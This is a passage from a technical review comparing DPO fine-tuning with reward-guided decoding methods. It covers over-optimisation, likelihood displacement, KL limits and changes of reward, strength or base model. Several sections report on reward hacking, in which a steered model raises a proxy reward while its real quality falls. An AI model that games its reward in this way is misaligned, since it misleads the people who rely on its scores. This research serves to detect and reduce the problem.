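In the reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score depended on the KL the model had reached rather than on the penalty used. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can stop a model before its gold score declines but does not improve the score at a given KL.

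### DPO over-optimises without a reward model

Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward is still an estimate fitted to a limited set of preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and related methods deteriorate at high KL divergence from the reference model, much as older methods with a separate reward model do. The decline often began during the first pass through the training data.

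Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, varied β on Llama 3.1 and found that at β = 0.01 the quality of DPO's answers collapsed so badly that its safety score became meaningless. They cite earlier work in which DPO did best near β = 0.1 and worse at both 0.01 and 1. In their own runs, changing β did not predictably control the distance from the reference model. This is consistent with the earlier point that, with one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. A developer who wants to limit DPO's drift therefore has to measure the KL divergence instead of relying on β.

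### Why preferred answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. In the earlier example, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a loss of 0.554 at β = 0.1. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss, although the preferred answer is then 0.37 times as likely as under the reference model. Researchers call this drop in probability "likelihood displacement".

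The gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, but both pushes act on the same weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small training step, they change in proportion to

- ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l for the preferred answer,
- g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² for the rejected answer.

Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 1.6, so the changes are −0.6 for the preferred answer and −2.4 for the rejected one. The gap grows and the loss falls, but both answers become less likely. This can happen when the answers are similar, so that their gradients point in similar directions, and the rejected answer has the larger gradient, as improbable text tends to.

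When Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked Gemma 2 during training, the likelihood of preferred answers dropped sharply under DPO. It also dropped under SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels to reverse or discard some pairs and to require a larger gap between the two answers in others. The lost probability moves to answers outside the pair, which may be worse than either answer in it.

The probability of a preferred answer can fall without harm. In the example with openings A and B, people would almost always prefer B to the bad A answer, but π_opt still lowers the probability of B from 50% to 21% because the good A answer is better than both. Displacement is harmful when the lost probability goes to poor answers, which a plot of preferred-answer likelihoods cannot show.

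Later variants try to limit the drift in different ways. IPO penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target, which stops the gap from growing indefinitely. However, it still looks only at the gap, so both answers can sink together. Suan adds a separate penalty for each answer in the pair:

β · log cosh(½ log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]).

Before multiplication by β, this penalty totals 0.55 for log-ratios of +2 and −1, and 1.45 for −1 and −4. Suan therefore penalises the two cases differently, while DPO gives them the same loss.

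Cherednichenko and Klypa tested the methods on models from eight families, trained on safety preferences. DPO made the models much safer, but they refused more harmless requests and their answers got worse. IPO avoided most of that damage but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the same side effects. The comparison favours Suan, though, because the researchers chose its settings through their own trials but ran the other methods with the defaults from their original papers.

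### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar text

Over-optimisation also depends on how well the reward generalises to text unlike the training pairs. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it, while DPO's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit rewards often generalise worse than explicit reward models, especially when the wording changes. They attribute this to implicit rewards relying more on superficial features of individual tokens. For example, training that raises the probability of an answer beginning "No, that is dangerous" may hardly raise the implicit reward of a paraphrase such as "Mixing them releases toxic gas", because the two share almost no tokens. An explicit reward model can score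 both answers alike if the network represents their meanings similarly.

They also present evidence against a competing explanation, that implicit rewards do badly wherever writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. Swamy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the success of two-stage training, but theirs concerns how reinforcement learning narrows the search for a good model, so the new evidence does not directly refute it.

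This gives explicit reward models an advantage for scoring finished answers, but guided decoders mostly score unfinished ones. GenARM may not benefit at all, because its reward is also a sum of token log-probabilities and could have the same weakness.

### Two ways for guidance to fail

At high λ, ARGS's average reward fell and its output became less coherent. This is not over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense, because Khanov and colleagues measured the reward with the same model that steered the decoder, so stronger steering lowered the reward it was meant to raise.

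In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this over-steering and distinguish it from reward hacking, in which the score rises while quality falls. They produced reward hacking by running ARGS on Qwen3-8B with the Anthropic prompts. They saw none at a steering strength of λ = 0.5. At higher strengths, up to λ = 2, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the unsteered answers better in more than 60% of cases.

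Capping the reward at 2 or 5 lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's evaluation at the higher strengths, and hacking did not appear with the cap of 2. If no score is below zero, a cap of 2 at λ = 2 lets the reward override the language model only where the log-probability gap is under 4, equivalent to odds of about 55 to 1. A cap of 5 raises this limit to about 22,000 to 1. However, capping makes all scores above the cap equal, so the decoder can no longer distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

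Wang and colleagues replace the raw score with an S-shaped function of it, centred on a threshold for each prompt. Scores well below the threshold become almost zero, and scores well above it approach a fixed maximum. GPT-4 rated ARGS with this change at least as good as plain ARGS in 59% to 75% of comparisons.

The same paper found that tokenwise CD's average reward fell quickly as λ rose, even at small values, with Llama 3 8B Instruct and the reward model Skywork-Llama. Switching to another reward model, UltraRM, prevented the collapse, but the best gain was only 0.06, and doubling the training data did not help. On the same prompts with Skywork-Llama, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. Wang and colleagues suspect that CD's scorer generalises poorly to unfamiliar answers, and call the problem a fundamental limitation of the CD procedure in this setting. Since CD did improve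 Qwen3-8B, the evidence suggests a narrower problem with this scorer on this language model, and it does not cover blockwise selection.

Mudgal and colleagues studied only KL divergences below 10. Most developers would want to stay in that range, but the results don't show where controlled decoding's quality peaks or how fast it then falls.

Finding a trustworthy grader is difficult too. Wang and colleagues had several reward models rank ten answers to each prompt. Another Skywork model, built on Qwen3, disagreed with UltraRM about which answer was better in 40% of pairs. The two ranked the same answer first for only 20% of prompts, where random choice would give 10%. A gain under one reward model may therefore not appear under another, even if the steering has not exploited any particular error in the first.

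### Reward hacking in best-of-K

Recent theory on reward hacking during generation mostly concerns best-of-K and its relatives, which choose among finished answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, show why KL can be a weak safeguard for them. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's answers. On a steered model's answers, the average error can be as large as

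ε · √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is a measure of distance that reacts much more strongly than KL to large increases in probability. If steering always returns an answer that the reference model writes 1% of the time, the KL is 4.6 but the average error can reach ten times ε.

One response is to make selection less aggressive. The usual softened form of best-of-K weights each candidate by exp(reward/β) to approximate π_opt. Inference-time pessimism, which Hsu and colleagues credit to Huang and colleagues (2025), makes the weight proportional to the reward instead. With two equally likely candidates that score 0.5 and 1, the exponential rule at β = 0.1 favours the second by 148 to 1, and the linear rule by 2 to 1. The linear rule does far less damage if the reward model has overrated the second candidate, but it loses much of the benefit of sampling if the score is right. Reaching π_opt exactly is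 therefore desirable only to the extent that the reward can be trusted.

Best-of-Tails adjusts the selection rule to each prompt. It uses the candidates' scores to estimate how many lie near the top of the range. When very high scores are rare, it selects almost as aggressively as best-of-K, and when they are common, it moves towards the linear rule. Hsu and colleagues report that it outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Like best-of-K, blockwise CD picks the highest-scoring candidate, so it may have the same weakness. However, the theorems for finished answers do not cover blockwise CD, because it picks repeatedly and uses predicted rewards.

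### What diversity and coherence scores miss

ARGS's lead over DPO in diversity, reported earlier, came from a test in which the DPO model was probably defective. Wang and colleagues measured newer models, with the guidance strength set just below the point where either failure began. They did not include DPO. Each cell gives diversity followed by coherence, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer:

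| Language model and prompts | Unsteered | ARGS | Tokenwise CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Anthropic | 0.80 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, Stanford Human Preferences | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, Anthropic | 0.81 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.61 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, Stanford Human Preferences | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.65 | – |

Moderate guidance changed these scores by at most 0.03. The figures come from greedy decoding, so they may not apply to PARGS, which samples its tokens, or to FaRMA, which scores prefixes differently.

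Neither diversity nor coherence scores are a good test for over-optimisation. The diversity score counts repeated phrases within one answer, so a model that gave every user the same answer would get full marks if that answer repeated no phrases. An answer that only restates the question would score well for coherence.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that a model can move very far from its starting point without this being apparent from its diversity and coherence scores. They compared best-of-256 with AISP, which steers a frozen model by adding vectors to its internal states. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, AISP scored 0.73 for diversity and 0.66 for coherence, while best-of-256 scored 0.69 and 0.67. But AISP's KL, measured on prefixes written by the reference model, was about 304, while the KL of best-of-256 cannot exceed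 4.6.

### Steering less, or only where needed

Entesari and colleagues' own method, MISVO, also adds vectors to the internal states, just before the layer that produces the token probabilities. Two vectors of equal length can change those probabilities by very different amounts, so MISVO penalises the estimated change instead of the length. The penalty for a token is about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the reference probabilities. A vector that raises all logits equally incurs no penalty because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

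In a test on 100 prompts, the penalty reduced the KL from 162 to 47.5 and raised the average best reward per prompt from 9.31 to 9.60, compared with 8.89 for best-of-256. MISVO's KL is still at least ten times that of best-of-256, so its intervention is small only compared with similar methods. The same reward model was used to steer and score the answers, so part of the higher reward may come from exploiting that model. MISVO also intervenes on every prompt, including those the language model would have answered well unaided.

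*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid changing answers that are already good. Its scorer estimates V, the probability that the reference model will finish a prefix safely. The decoder rejects any next token whose V is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose two tokens have values of 0.99 and 0.90. Tokenwise CD at λ = 10 would multiply the odds of the first against the second by about 2.5, although both are probably safe. A filter with c = 0.3 would keep both tokens and leave their odds unchanged.

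The method comes with a limit on unnecessary interventions. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt safely with probability p. Among its safe answers, the share that the filter would interrupt is at most

[c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p)/p].

For c = 0.3, this is 4.8% if p = 0.9, but 43% if p = 0.5. The proof uses the fact that, among answers that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, stay constant on average from one token to the next, and such a quantity rarely climbs far above its starting value. The theorem assumes exact values, so in practice Einbinder and colleagues set c using a separate sample of safe answers, which restores a guarantee for an imperfect scorer.

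The filter was compared with ARGS, CD and CARDS, with all four using the same value estimates. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest to the unsteered model's, and its balance of safety and helpfulness was comparable or better. When the unsteered model's answer was already safe, the other three methods lost some safety and helpfulness, while the filter caused no significant loss. When that answer was unsafe, all four performed similarly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supplied both the scorer's training labels and the final safety grades, so the tests would not reveal whether the filter had learned that model's mistakes.

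A further test added random noise to the values, with a standard deviation of up to twice their normal variation within an answer. The table gives the share of harmless answers without noise and with the most noise:

| Prompts | Unsteered | Filter | Tokenwise CD, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84% | 93.5% → 94.5% | 90.5% → 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% → 87.5% | 79.5% → 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 88.5% → 87.0% |

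Einbinder and colleagues emphasise that the filter beat CD in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. But noise reduced the filter's score by six points on PKU-SafeRLHF and did not change CD's. Noise could have little effect on CD because, at λ = 0.2, values between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. The test supports the claim that the filter is safer than weak CD, but provides little evidence about which method is more sensitive to a bad scorer.

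### Which route is safer at equal KL

No experiment reviewed here shows whether DPO or guided decoding is safer at the same KL. Mudgal and colleagues came closest with a dialogue test in which they plotted win rate against KL. But their DPO baseline was online, and they stopped at a KL of 10, so the test could not show which method declines first under stronger steering.

The curves may differ because a token-level decoder makes no change where all the candidates score equally, while DPO alters weights that the model uses for every prompt. Some of DPO's KL probably comes from changes unrelated to the reward. If so, DPO may resemble PPO in Gao and colleagues' tests, gaining less reward than best-of-K at a given KL but also over-optimising less. Guided decoders have a separate source of error because they act at every token on scores for unfinished text.

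The missing experiment would give every method the same labels from one gold reward model. DPO would train on the labelled pairs, and the decoders would use a proxy trained on them. Researchers would then increase the optimisation strength of offline DPO, online DPO, ARGS or PARGS, and both forms of CD until each method's gold score had clearly passed its peak. They would also need to plot gold score against proxy score where a method has a proxy, because two methods at the same KL may have optimised the reward to very different degrees.

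## Experiments on changing the reward, the strength or the base model

After steering a model, a developer may want to change the reward, the mix of rewards, the strength of the steering or the base model (the reference model that the method starts from). DPO needs retraining for a new reward or base model but has workarounds for a new mix or strength, although papers on guided decoding often say that it needs retraining for all four changes. Some guided decoders also need a newly trained scorer for a new reward, and perhaps for a new base model.

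| Change | DPO | Reward-guided decoding | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward | Label pairs and train again | Plug in or train a reward model | Score rollouts and train a prefix scorer |
| New mix of existing rewards | Retrain, or combine existing models | Change the weights | Change the weights |
| New strength | Retrain, or use DeRa | Change λ | Change λ or K |
| New base model | Train again | Retune λ | Retune λ or K, and perhaps retrain the scorer on new rollouts |

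DeRa, short for decoding-time realignment, blends the outputs of a model before and after fine-tuning.

### A new reward or a new mix

ARGS can use any existing reward model immediately, because it applies the scores directly to unfinished text. CD has to train a prefix scorer first. The reference model's answers don't depend on the reward, so a developer who has saved them only needs to rescore them before training on a new reward. DPO can also reuse saved answers by relabelling them as new preference pairs, but it has to retrain the language model.

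Mixing rewards matters because they often conflict. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) scored answers from Phi-2, a small language model, for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two scores correlated at −0.51 on one dataset and −0.61 on another, so more helpful answers tended to be less harmless.

Mudgal and colleagues tested combining rewards with blockwise CD-FUDGE. When the decoder followed only the scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answers also grew longer. They then gave length a negative weight during generation, which kept the answers at their original length but lowered the win rate. They changed the combination without training anything, and they describe this experiment as impossible with DPO, which would need retraining for every combination.

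The weights still need care, because each reward has its own scale. In this test, one reward was the logarithm of the answer's length, and the other was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the answer was good. Halving either the length or the probability lowers the corresponding reward by 0.69. With equal and opposite weights, halving the length would therefore offset a drop in the probability from 100% to 50%.

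CD's use of the average reward makes its guidance inexact for whole answers, but it is an advantage when combining rewards. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so adding separately trained value functions gives exactly the value function of the combined reward. Soft values don't add up in this way. Suppose opening A leads half the time to an answer that scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and half the time to the reverse, while opening B always leads to 0.55 on both. The combined reward is 1 after A and 1.1 after B, so B is better. At β = 1, each reward has a soft value of 0.62 after A, and adding them gives 1.24, which would wrongly rank A above B. Q♯ would have the same problem if it learned a separate distribution for each reward, because those distributions don't show which rewards occur together.

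Han and colleagues used this additivity in Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) to combine three qualities of a summary: faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness. With equal weights, VAS did better than both PPO trained on the summed reward and Rewarded Soup, which trains one PPO model per reward and averages their weights. The PPO model trained on the summed reward balanced the three qualities reasonably well midway through training but later collapsed on one of them, so stopping it earlier would have made a stronger baseline. The comparison didn't include DPO.

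Developers can also average the weights of DPO models. If two fine-tuned models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the mixed model has weights wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂ and generates text at the usual speed. The result isn't guaranteed to be optimal for the mixed reward, because a network's outputs don't change linearly with its weights. Developers can instead run both models and average their log-probabilities, which takes two passes per token. For whole answers, this average would be exactly optimal for the mixed reward if both models were optimal for their own rewards at the same β.

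Fu and colleagues count how many language models each approach has to train for N rewards and M different mixes:

| Approach | Models to train | Can add a reward without starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | M | No |
| Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) | M | No |
| Personalised soups (weight averaging) | N | Yes |
| Rewards-in-context (RiC), with the mix stated in the prompt | 1 | No |
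| Their own method, MCA | 0 | Yes |

For ten mixes of three rewards, MODPO would train ten models and weight averaging only three. Weight averaging would need one more model for a fourth reward. MCA trains nothing because it steers with prompts. For each reward, it compares the model's next-token probabilities under a prompt that encourages the quality with those under a prompt that discourages it. Finding the prompts still requires a reward model for each quality, and three qualities would take six passes per token. On the SafeRLHF dataset, MCA raised the average score of a supervised fine-tuned Llama 2 7B from 0.42 to 1.16, but that of the PPO-tuned version only from 1.29 to 1.30.

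Small adapters make it practical to store many DPO models. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has 4.2 million parameters. At 2 bytes each, these take up about 8 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full 7-billion-parameter model. A server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and load the adapter that suits each request. Each adapter still requires its own training run and works only with the base model it was trained on.

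Shen and colleagues tested mixing with LLMdoctor, which steers a large model with a smaller "doctor" model. They trained one doctor for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then multiplied the base model's token probabilities by both doctors' probabilities, each raised to an adjustable power. They report a better compromise between the two goals than rival methods, including weight averaging, at every setting. As in the VAS test, the method's inventors ran the comparison.

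### A new strength

In tokenwise decoding, λ can differ for every user or request. Han and colleagues rewarded Llama 2 7B for brevity and found that the average number of words fell steadily as λ rose. With a reward for formality, answers to one prompt changed from jokes and emojis to technical prose. CD and VAS can use the same scorer at every λ because the average reward under π_ref doesn't depend on λ. A scorer trained on the output of an already guided model, as in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, lacks this property because its values depend on the λ used in training.

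Han and colleagues argue that a PPO model offers no such control because each strength requires a new training run. But DeRa, published three months earlier, provides it for models tuned with either PPO or DPO. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the formula for π_opt. Dividing β by m raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power m, and that factor is proportional to the ratio between the tuned model and the reference model. The decoder therefore samples the next token v after a prefix s from

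log π_m(v|s) = (1 − m) · log π_ref(v|s) + m · log π_tuned(v|s) + constant.

Setting m = 0 gives the reference model, and m = 1 gives the tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the tuning, and values above 1 extend it beyond what training produced. (The DeRa paper writes λ for m.) For example, the reference model might give "Yes" and "No" log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2, while the tuned model gives them −1.2 and −0.5. At m = 2, "No" then scores 2(−0.5) − (−1.2) = 0.2 and "Yes" scores 2(−1.2) − (−0.5) = −1.9. Between these two tokens, "No" has a probability of 89%, up from 67% in the tuned model.

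The formula is exact for whole answers if the tuned model is optimal, but only approximate for single tokens. In the running example, where half the answers after A earn 1 and all others earn 0, the optimal model at β = 1 starts with A 65% of the time. Halving β should raise this to 81%, but DeRa with m = 2 gives 78%. The error arises because soft values change with β, and DeRa only rescales the ones the tuned model learned at its original β.

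Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5-Large model that they had tuned by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. They tried six values of m between 0.5 and 10, retrained the model at the corresponding values of β, and had PaLM 2 Large judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The DeRa and retrained models generally performed alike, even for m above 1. With both methods, a weaker KL penalty than the original gave better summaries.

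The DPO experiments used Zephyr 7B, whose developers have published the weights from before and after DPO. Changing m from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 changed the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, as expected. When a user asked how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at m = 0 and refused at m = 1. It still refused at m = 10, but words in its reply had begun to run together. A PaLM 2 model tuned to rewrite arguments without inventing new ones invented fewer at m = 2, but at m = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added nonsense.

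DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for generation, according to Liu and colleagues. If the tuning used LoRA, the two models that DeRa runs share most of their weights, which removes most of the extra memory but not the second pass. Averaging the weights of the two models avoids the extra time and memory, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse. They also suggest using DeRa only to find a good strength and then retraining once at that strength, so that generation takes no extra time or memory. This suits developers who want a single good setting more than those who want the strength to be adjustable for each user.

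*REAR* applies the same blend to preferences stated in words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, run one unmodified model twice, with and without the user's preference in the prompt. They score an answer by

(1 − m) · log π(answer | question) + m · log π(answer | question, preference).

With m above 1, the preference counts for more than in ordinary generation. For example, if a student wants enjoyable ways to learn mathematics but dislikes games, a higher m should favour answers that avoid games. REAR samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, or uses the score in a tree search. It needs no reward model or training, but the user has to be able to state the preference, and the model has to be able to identify answers that satisfy it.

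### A new base model

Mudgal and colleagues also tested whether a prefix scorer still works when the language model changes, which would have required retraining the DPO model. They trained scorers with CD-Q on PaLM 2-XXS and used them to steer larger models, PaLM 2-S for answer length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both tests CD-Q performed on par with best-of-K, the strongest baseline. They conclude that the scorer generalises well to other base models.

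Rashid and colleagues argue instead that a value function needs retraining on fresh rollouts for each new base model, because it predicts how a particular model will finish an answer. In principle they are right. Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. If the old model turns opening A into a good answer half the time, and opening B always earns 0.6, a correct value function ranks B higher. If a stronger model turns A into a good answer 90% of the time, A should score 0.9, but the old value function still ranks B higher.

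Whether this matters in practice depends on how often a new model changes the order of the candidates. A model that is somewhat better at finishing every answer raises all the values and may leave the order unchanged. PaLM 2 models of different sizes are an easy case because they come from one family and probably make similar choices. Matching best-of-K doesn't settle the question either, because the gap between the two methods varies with the model for reasons other than transfer. On its original model, the same kind of scorer failed to match best-of-K for helpfulness and harmlessness.

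The objection also applies in part to PARGS, Rashid and colleagues' alternative. Its prefix scores reflect how the answers in the preference dataset turned out, and other models or people may have written those answers. PARGS needs no new rollouts, but its scores were never matched to the base model. FaRMA's ideal score, the reward of the best possible ending, does not depend on the base model, although the model may almost never write that ending.

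A direct test of the transfer would be to train a second scorer on the new model's own rollouts and compare it with the transferred scorer at equal KL. The test should include a base model from another family and both blockwise and tokenwise CD. Blockwise selection uses only the order of the scores, so it may still work when a transfer makes tokenwise guidance worse, since tokenwise guidance also depends on the size of the differences between scores. A first check that takes less compute would be to sample several completions per prefix from the new model and compare the average reward for each prefix with the old scorer's prediction.

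### Small guides for large models

Transfer is most valuable when the guide is much smaller than the model it steers. With standard training, DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model needs over 1,100 GB of memory, about ten times as much as training a 7-billion-parameter guide.

Xu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide Tulu 2 models of increasing size. They measured win rates against the smallest Tulu 2 model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with an automatic judge. GenARM improved the base model at every size and beat both ARGS and best-of-16, which also used 7-billion-parameter reward models.

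Shen and colleagues ran a similar test with LLMdoctor on the 7-billion, 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They report that their 7-billion-parameter doctor beat DPO at every size. At the largest, LLMdoctor won 82.5% of comparisons and DPO 82.0%, after a correction for answer length. With 805 instructions, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 1.4 points, so this gap doesn't show that either method is better. Even a tie would be useful to someone who can't afford to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model. But the opponent was always the 7-billion-parameter model, which an unsteered 70-billion-parameter model should often beat anyway, so a high win rate by itself is weak evidence of good guidance.

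Shen and colleagues also argue that guides such as GenARM's limit large models, because the large model ends up imitating the small one. Under the decoding formula, this would happen only when the guidance is strong. If the large model favours a correct token over a wrong one by 9 to 1 and the guide favours the wrong one by 2 to 1, the combined odds at λ = 1 are 4.5 to 1 for the correct token. At λ = 4 they are 16 to 9 for the wrong one. LLMdoctor multiplies probabilities in the same way, so it has the same risk unless its doctor makes fewer such mistakes.

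Still smaller scorers can also improve a larger model, but the gains are more modest. Han and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia scorer on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 preferred the steered responses to those of the supervised fine-tuned model in 68% of comparisons, less often than with a larger scorer. In the earlier dialogue test, PARGS improved Llama 2 7B with a scorer about a twentieth of its size, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's responses to those of PARGS by two to one.

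### Closed weights, vocabularies and tuning

DPO needs access to the model's weights or a provider willing to run the training, but guided decoding can work without either. Han and colleagues showed this in 2024 by guiding GPT-3.5 to search for homes through a programming interface. They collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 queries, recorded whether each response succeeded, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia scorer on this data. During generation, OpenAI's service supplied scores for the five most likely next tokens. Their method, VAS, combined these with the Pythia scorer's scores and chose the token with the best result.

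| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | With VAS |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Instructions and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

The worked example alone helped far more than VAS alone, but VAS still added almost 22 points when combined with it. Success is easy to check in this task, so the scorer had cleaner training targets than human preferences would provide.

This kind of steering depends on what the provider reveals. If the right token isn't among the five, no scorer can select it, and if the provider stops returning probabilities, tokenwise guidance stops working. The decoder may also have to send a new request for every token, because its choice changes the prefix. Blockwise CD doesn't need probabilities, but the service must let the user continue a partly written answer. Best-of-K needs only complete answers. DeRa requires the most access, since it needs next-token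 probabilities from both the tuned and the untuned model.

GenARM, LLMdoctor and DeRa also work only if both models share a vocabulary. The Tulu 2 models do, so one guide can be used with every size. A scorer that reads the candidate text can work with a model from another family, as Pythia did with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. However, it may have to score an incomplete word, and retokenising the text after each new token can invalidate some of its cached calculations.

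Finally, a strength chosen for one pairing may be wrong for another even if the scorer transfers. In the earlier bleach example, the decoder switched from "Yes" to "No" at λ = 0.875. If the base model's log-probability gap in favour of "Yes" were three times as large, the decoder would switch only at λ = 2.6. Blockwise CD is less sensitive to such differences because K doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards or the probabilities. But K also needs retuning if the new model's K samples are nearly identical, because choosing the best of them then changes little.

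## Combining fine-tuning with guided decoding, and what developers use

A decoder can steer a DPO-trained model as easily as an untuned one, so the two approaches can be combined. Researchers who combine them differ mainly on where the guiding signal should come from. Technical reports on released models describe a different combination, in which developers alternate between DPO and reinforcement learning to update the weights.

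### Controlled decoding on top of DPO

Mudgal and colleagues used a prefix scorer trained with CD-Q for the original model, without retraining it, to steer a DPO-tuned model block by block. They chose K = 8 so that the decoder and DPO each contributed about 2.5 to the KL divergence, for a total of 5. The combination had about the same win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness as CD-Q alone with K = 32, while generating a quarter as much text per answer.

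The KL bound for blockwise selection explains most of the saving. One round of selection adds at most 2.50 to the KL with K = 32, and at most 1.20 with K = 8. If a typical answer took two blocks, the totals would be 5.0 and 2.4, close to the reported figures. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL, so getting half of the KL from DPO greatly reduces that number. DPO makes good answers more common, so fewer draws are needed to find one. If one block in 32 is good enough, 32 draws have a 64% chance of including at least one. If DPO raises the share to one in eight, eight draws have a 66% chance.

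The combination also had the best trade-off between win rate and KL, but only narrowly, and the way the KL was added up could account for the margin. If rewards follow a normal distribution and both stages push towards the same reward, KL grows with the square of the shift, so two equal shifts with a KL of 2.5 each have a combined KL of 10, not 5. Adding the two figures is right only if the stages change unrelated things, and otherwise it can understate the total. However, the figure for blockwise CD is an upper bound, which may overstate it. Neither issue affects the finding that the combination needs a smaller K for a given win rate.

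With K = 4, DPO plus blockwise CD-Q performed as well as DPO plus best-of-K, so CD's remaining advantage in that setting is that the user can start reading after one block. CD-Q alone had done best in the equal-budget length test, so the result depends on the reward. The combination is also less flexible, because a developer can swap the scorer for a new reward but the underlying DPO model will still favour the old one.

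### Alignment-Aware Decoding

A DPO-trained model comes with a token-level signal of its own, the log-ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, use this signal to steer the same model that produced it. Their method, AAD, needs no further training. At each position it takes three steps:

1. Run the DPO model and the reference model on the prefix.
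2. Keep only the tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least α times that of its likeliest token.
3. Choose the remaining token with the largest log[π_DPO/π_ref].

Suppose the DPO model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 5%, and the reference model gives them 70%, 15% and 1%. Greedy decoding from the DPO model picks the first. AAD with α = 0.1, the value used in the main tests, picks the second, because DPO doubled its probability and lowered the first token's. The third token's probability rose fivefold, but 5% is below the threshold of 6%, so the filter removes it. Without the filter, AAD would pick the third token, although a rise from 1% to 5% may be an accident of a small training set.

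Berdoz and colleagues argue that even a perfect DPO model inherits the reference model's biases. If the reference model favours the worse of two answers by 10 to 1, and their rewards differ by 1, then π_opt at β = 1 still favours the worse answer by 3.7 to 1. This is the compromise the KL objective is designed to make, though. AAD drops that compromise and selects for reward among the plausible tokens. It is equivalent to greedy decoding with DeRa at unlimited strength, with a filter added to keep the text fluent.

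The main test covered six preference datasets and four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The DPO models were trained on 10% of each training set. "Oracle" reward models, trained on the full set or obtained from outside, scored the answers. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, AAD had a higher average reward than greedy decoding before and after DPO, best-of-2 from the DPO model, and emulated fine-tuning (EFT), which in this set-up is DeRa with m = 4. Best-of-2 and EFT take about as much computation as AAD.

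For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Skywork dataset, three kinds of judge compared AAD with each rival. The table gives the share of comparisons that AAD won:

| Rival | Reward model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, before DPO | 74% | 77% | 71.7% |
| Greedy, after DPO | 72% | 76% | 58.7% |
| Best-of-2 | 74% | 75% | 73.5% |
| EFT | 68% | 73% | 70.8% |

People also preferred AAD to ordinary DPO, but their 58.7% preference was much weaker than the automatic judges'. The human study had 502 judgements. If they were spread evenly over the four rivals, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so the result is only about two standard errors above an even split. The automatic judges don't always agree with each other either. With the smallest Qwen model on the Nectar dataset, AAD beat greedy DPO in 84% of comparisons when scored by the reward model and in 44% when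 judged by GPT-4.

The DPO models in the main test were also lightly trained. On UltraFeedback, DPO with LoRA raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average reward only from 0.58 to 0.68, and AAD then raised it to 2.21. When Berdoz and colleagues trained all the weights instead, DPO reached 1.04 and AAD 1.59. Across the fully trained models, AAD came first in 8 of 12 combinations. They think AAD gains less here because full training puts more of the preference signal into the weights and leaves less for the decoder to recover. Some of AAD's lead in the main test is therefore probably due to weak fine-tuning.

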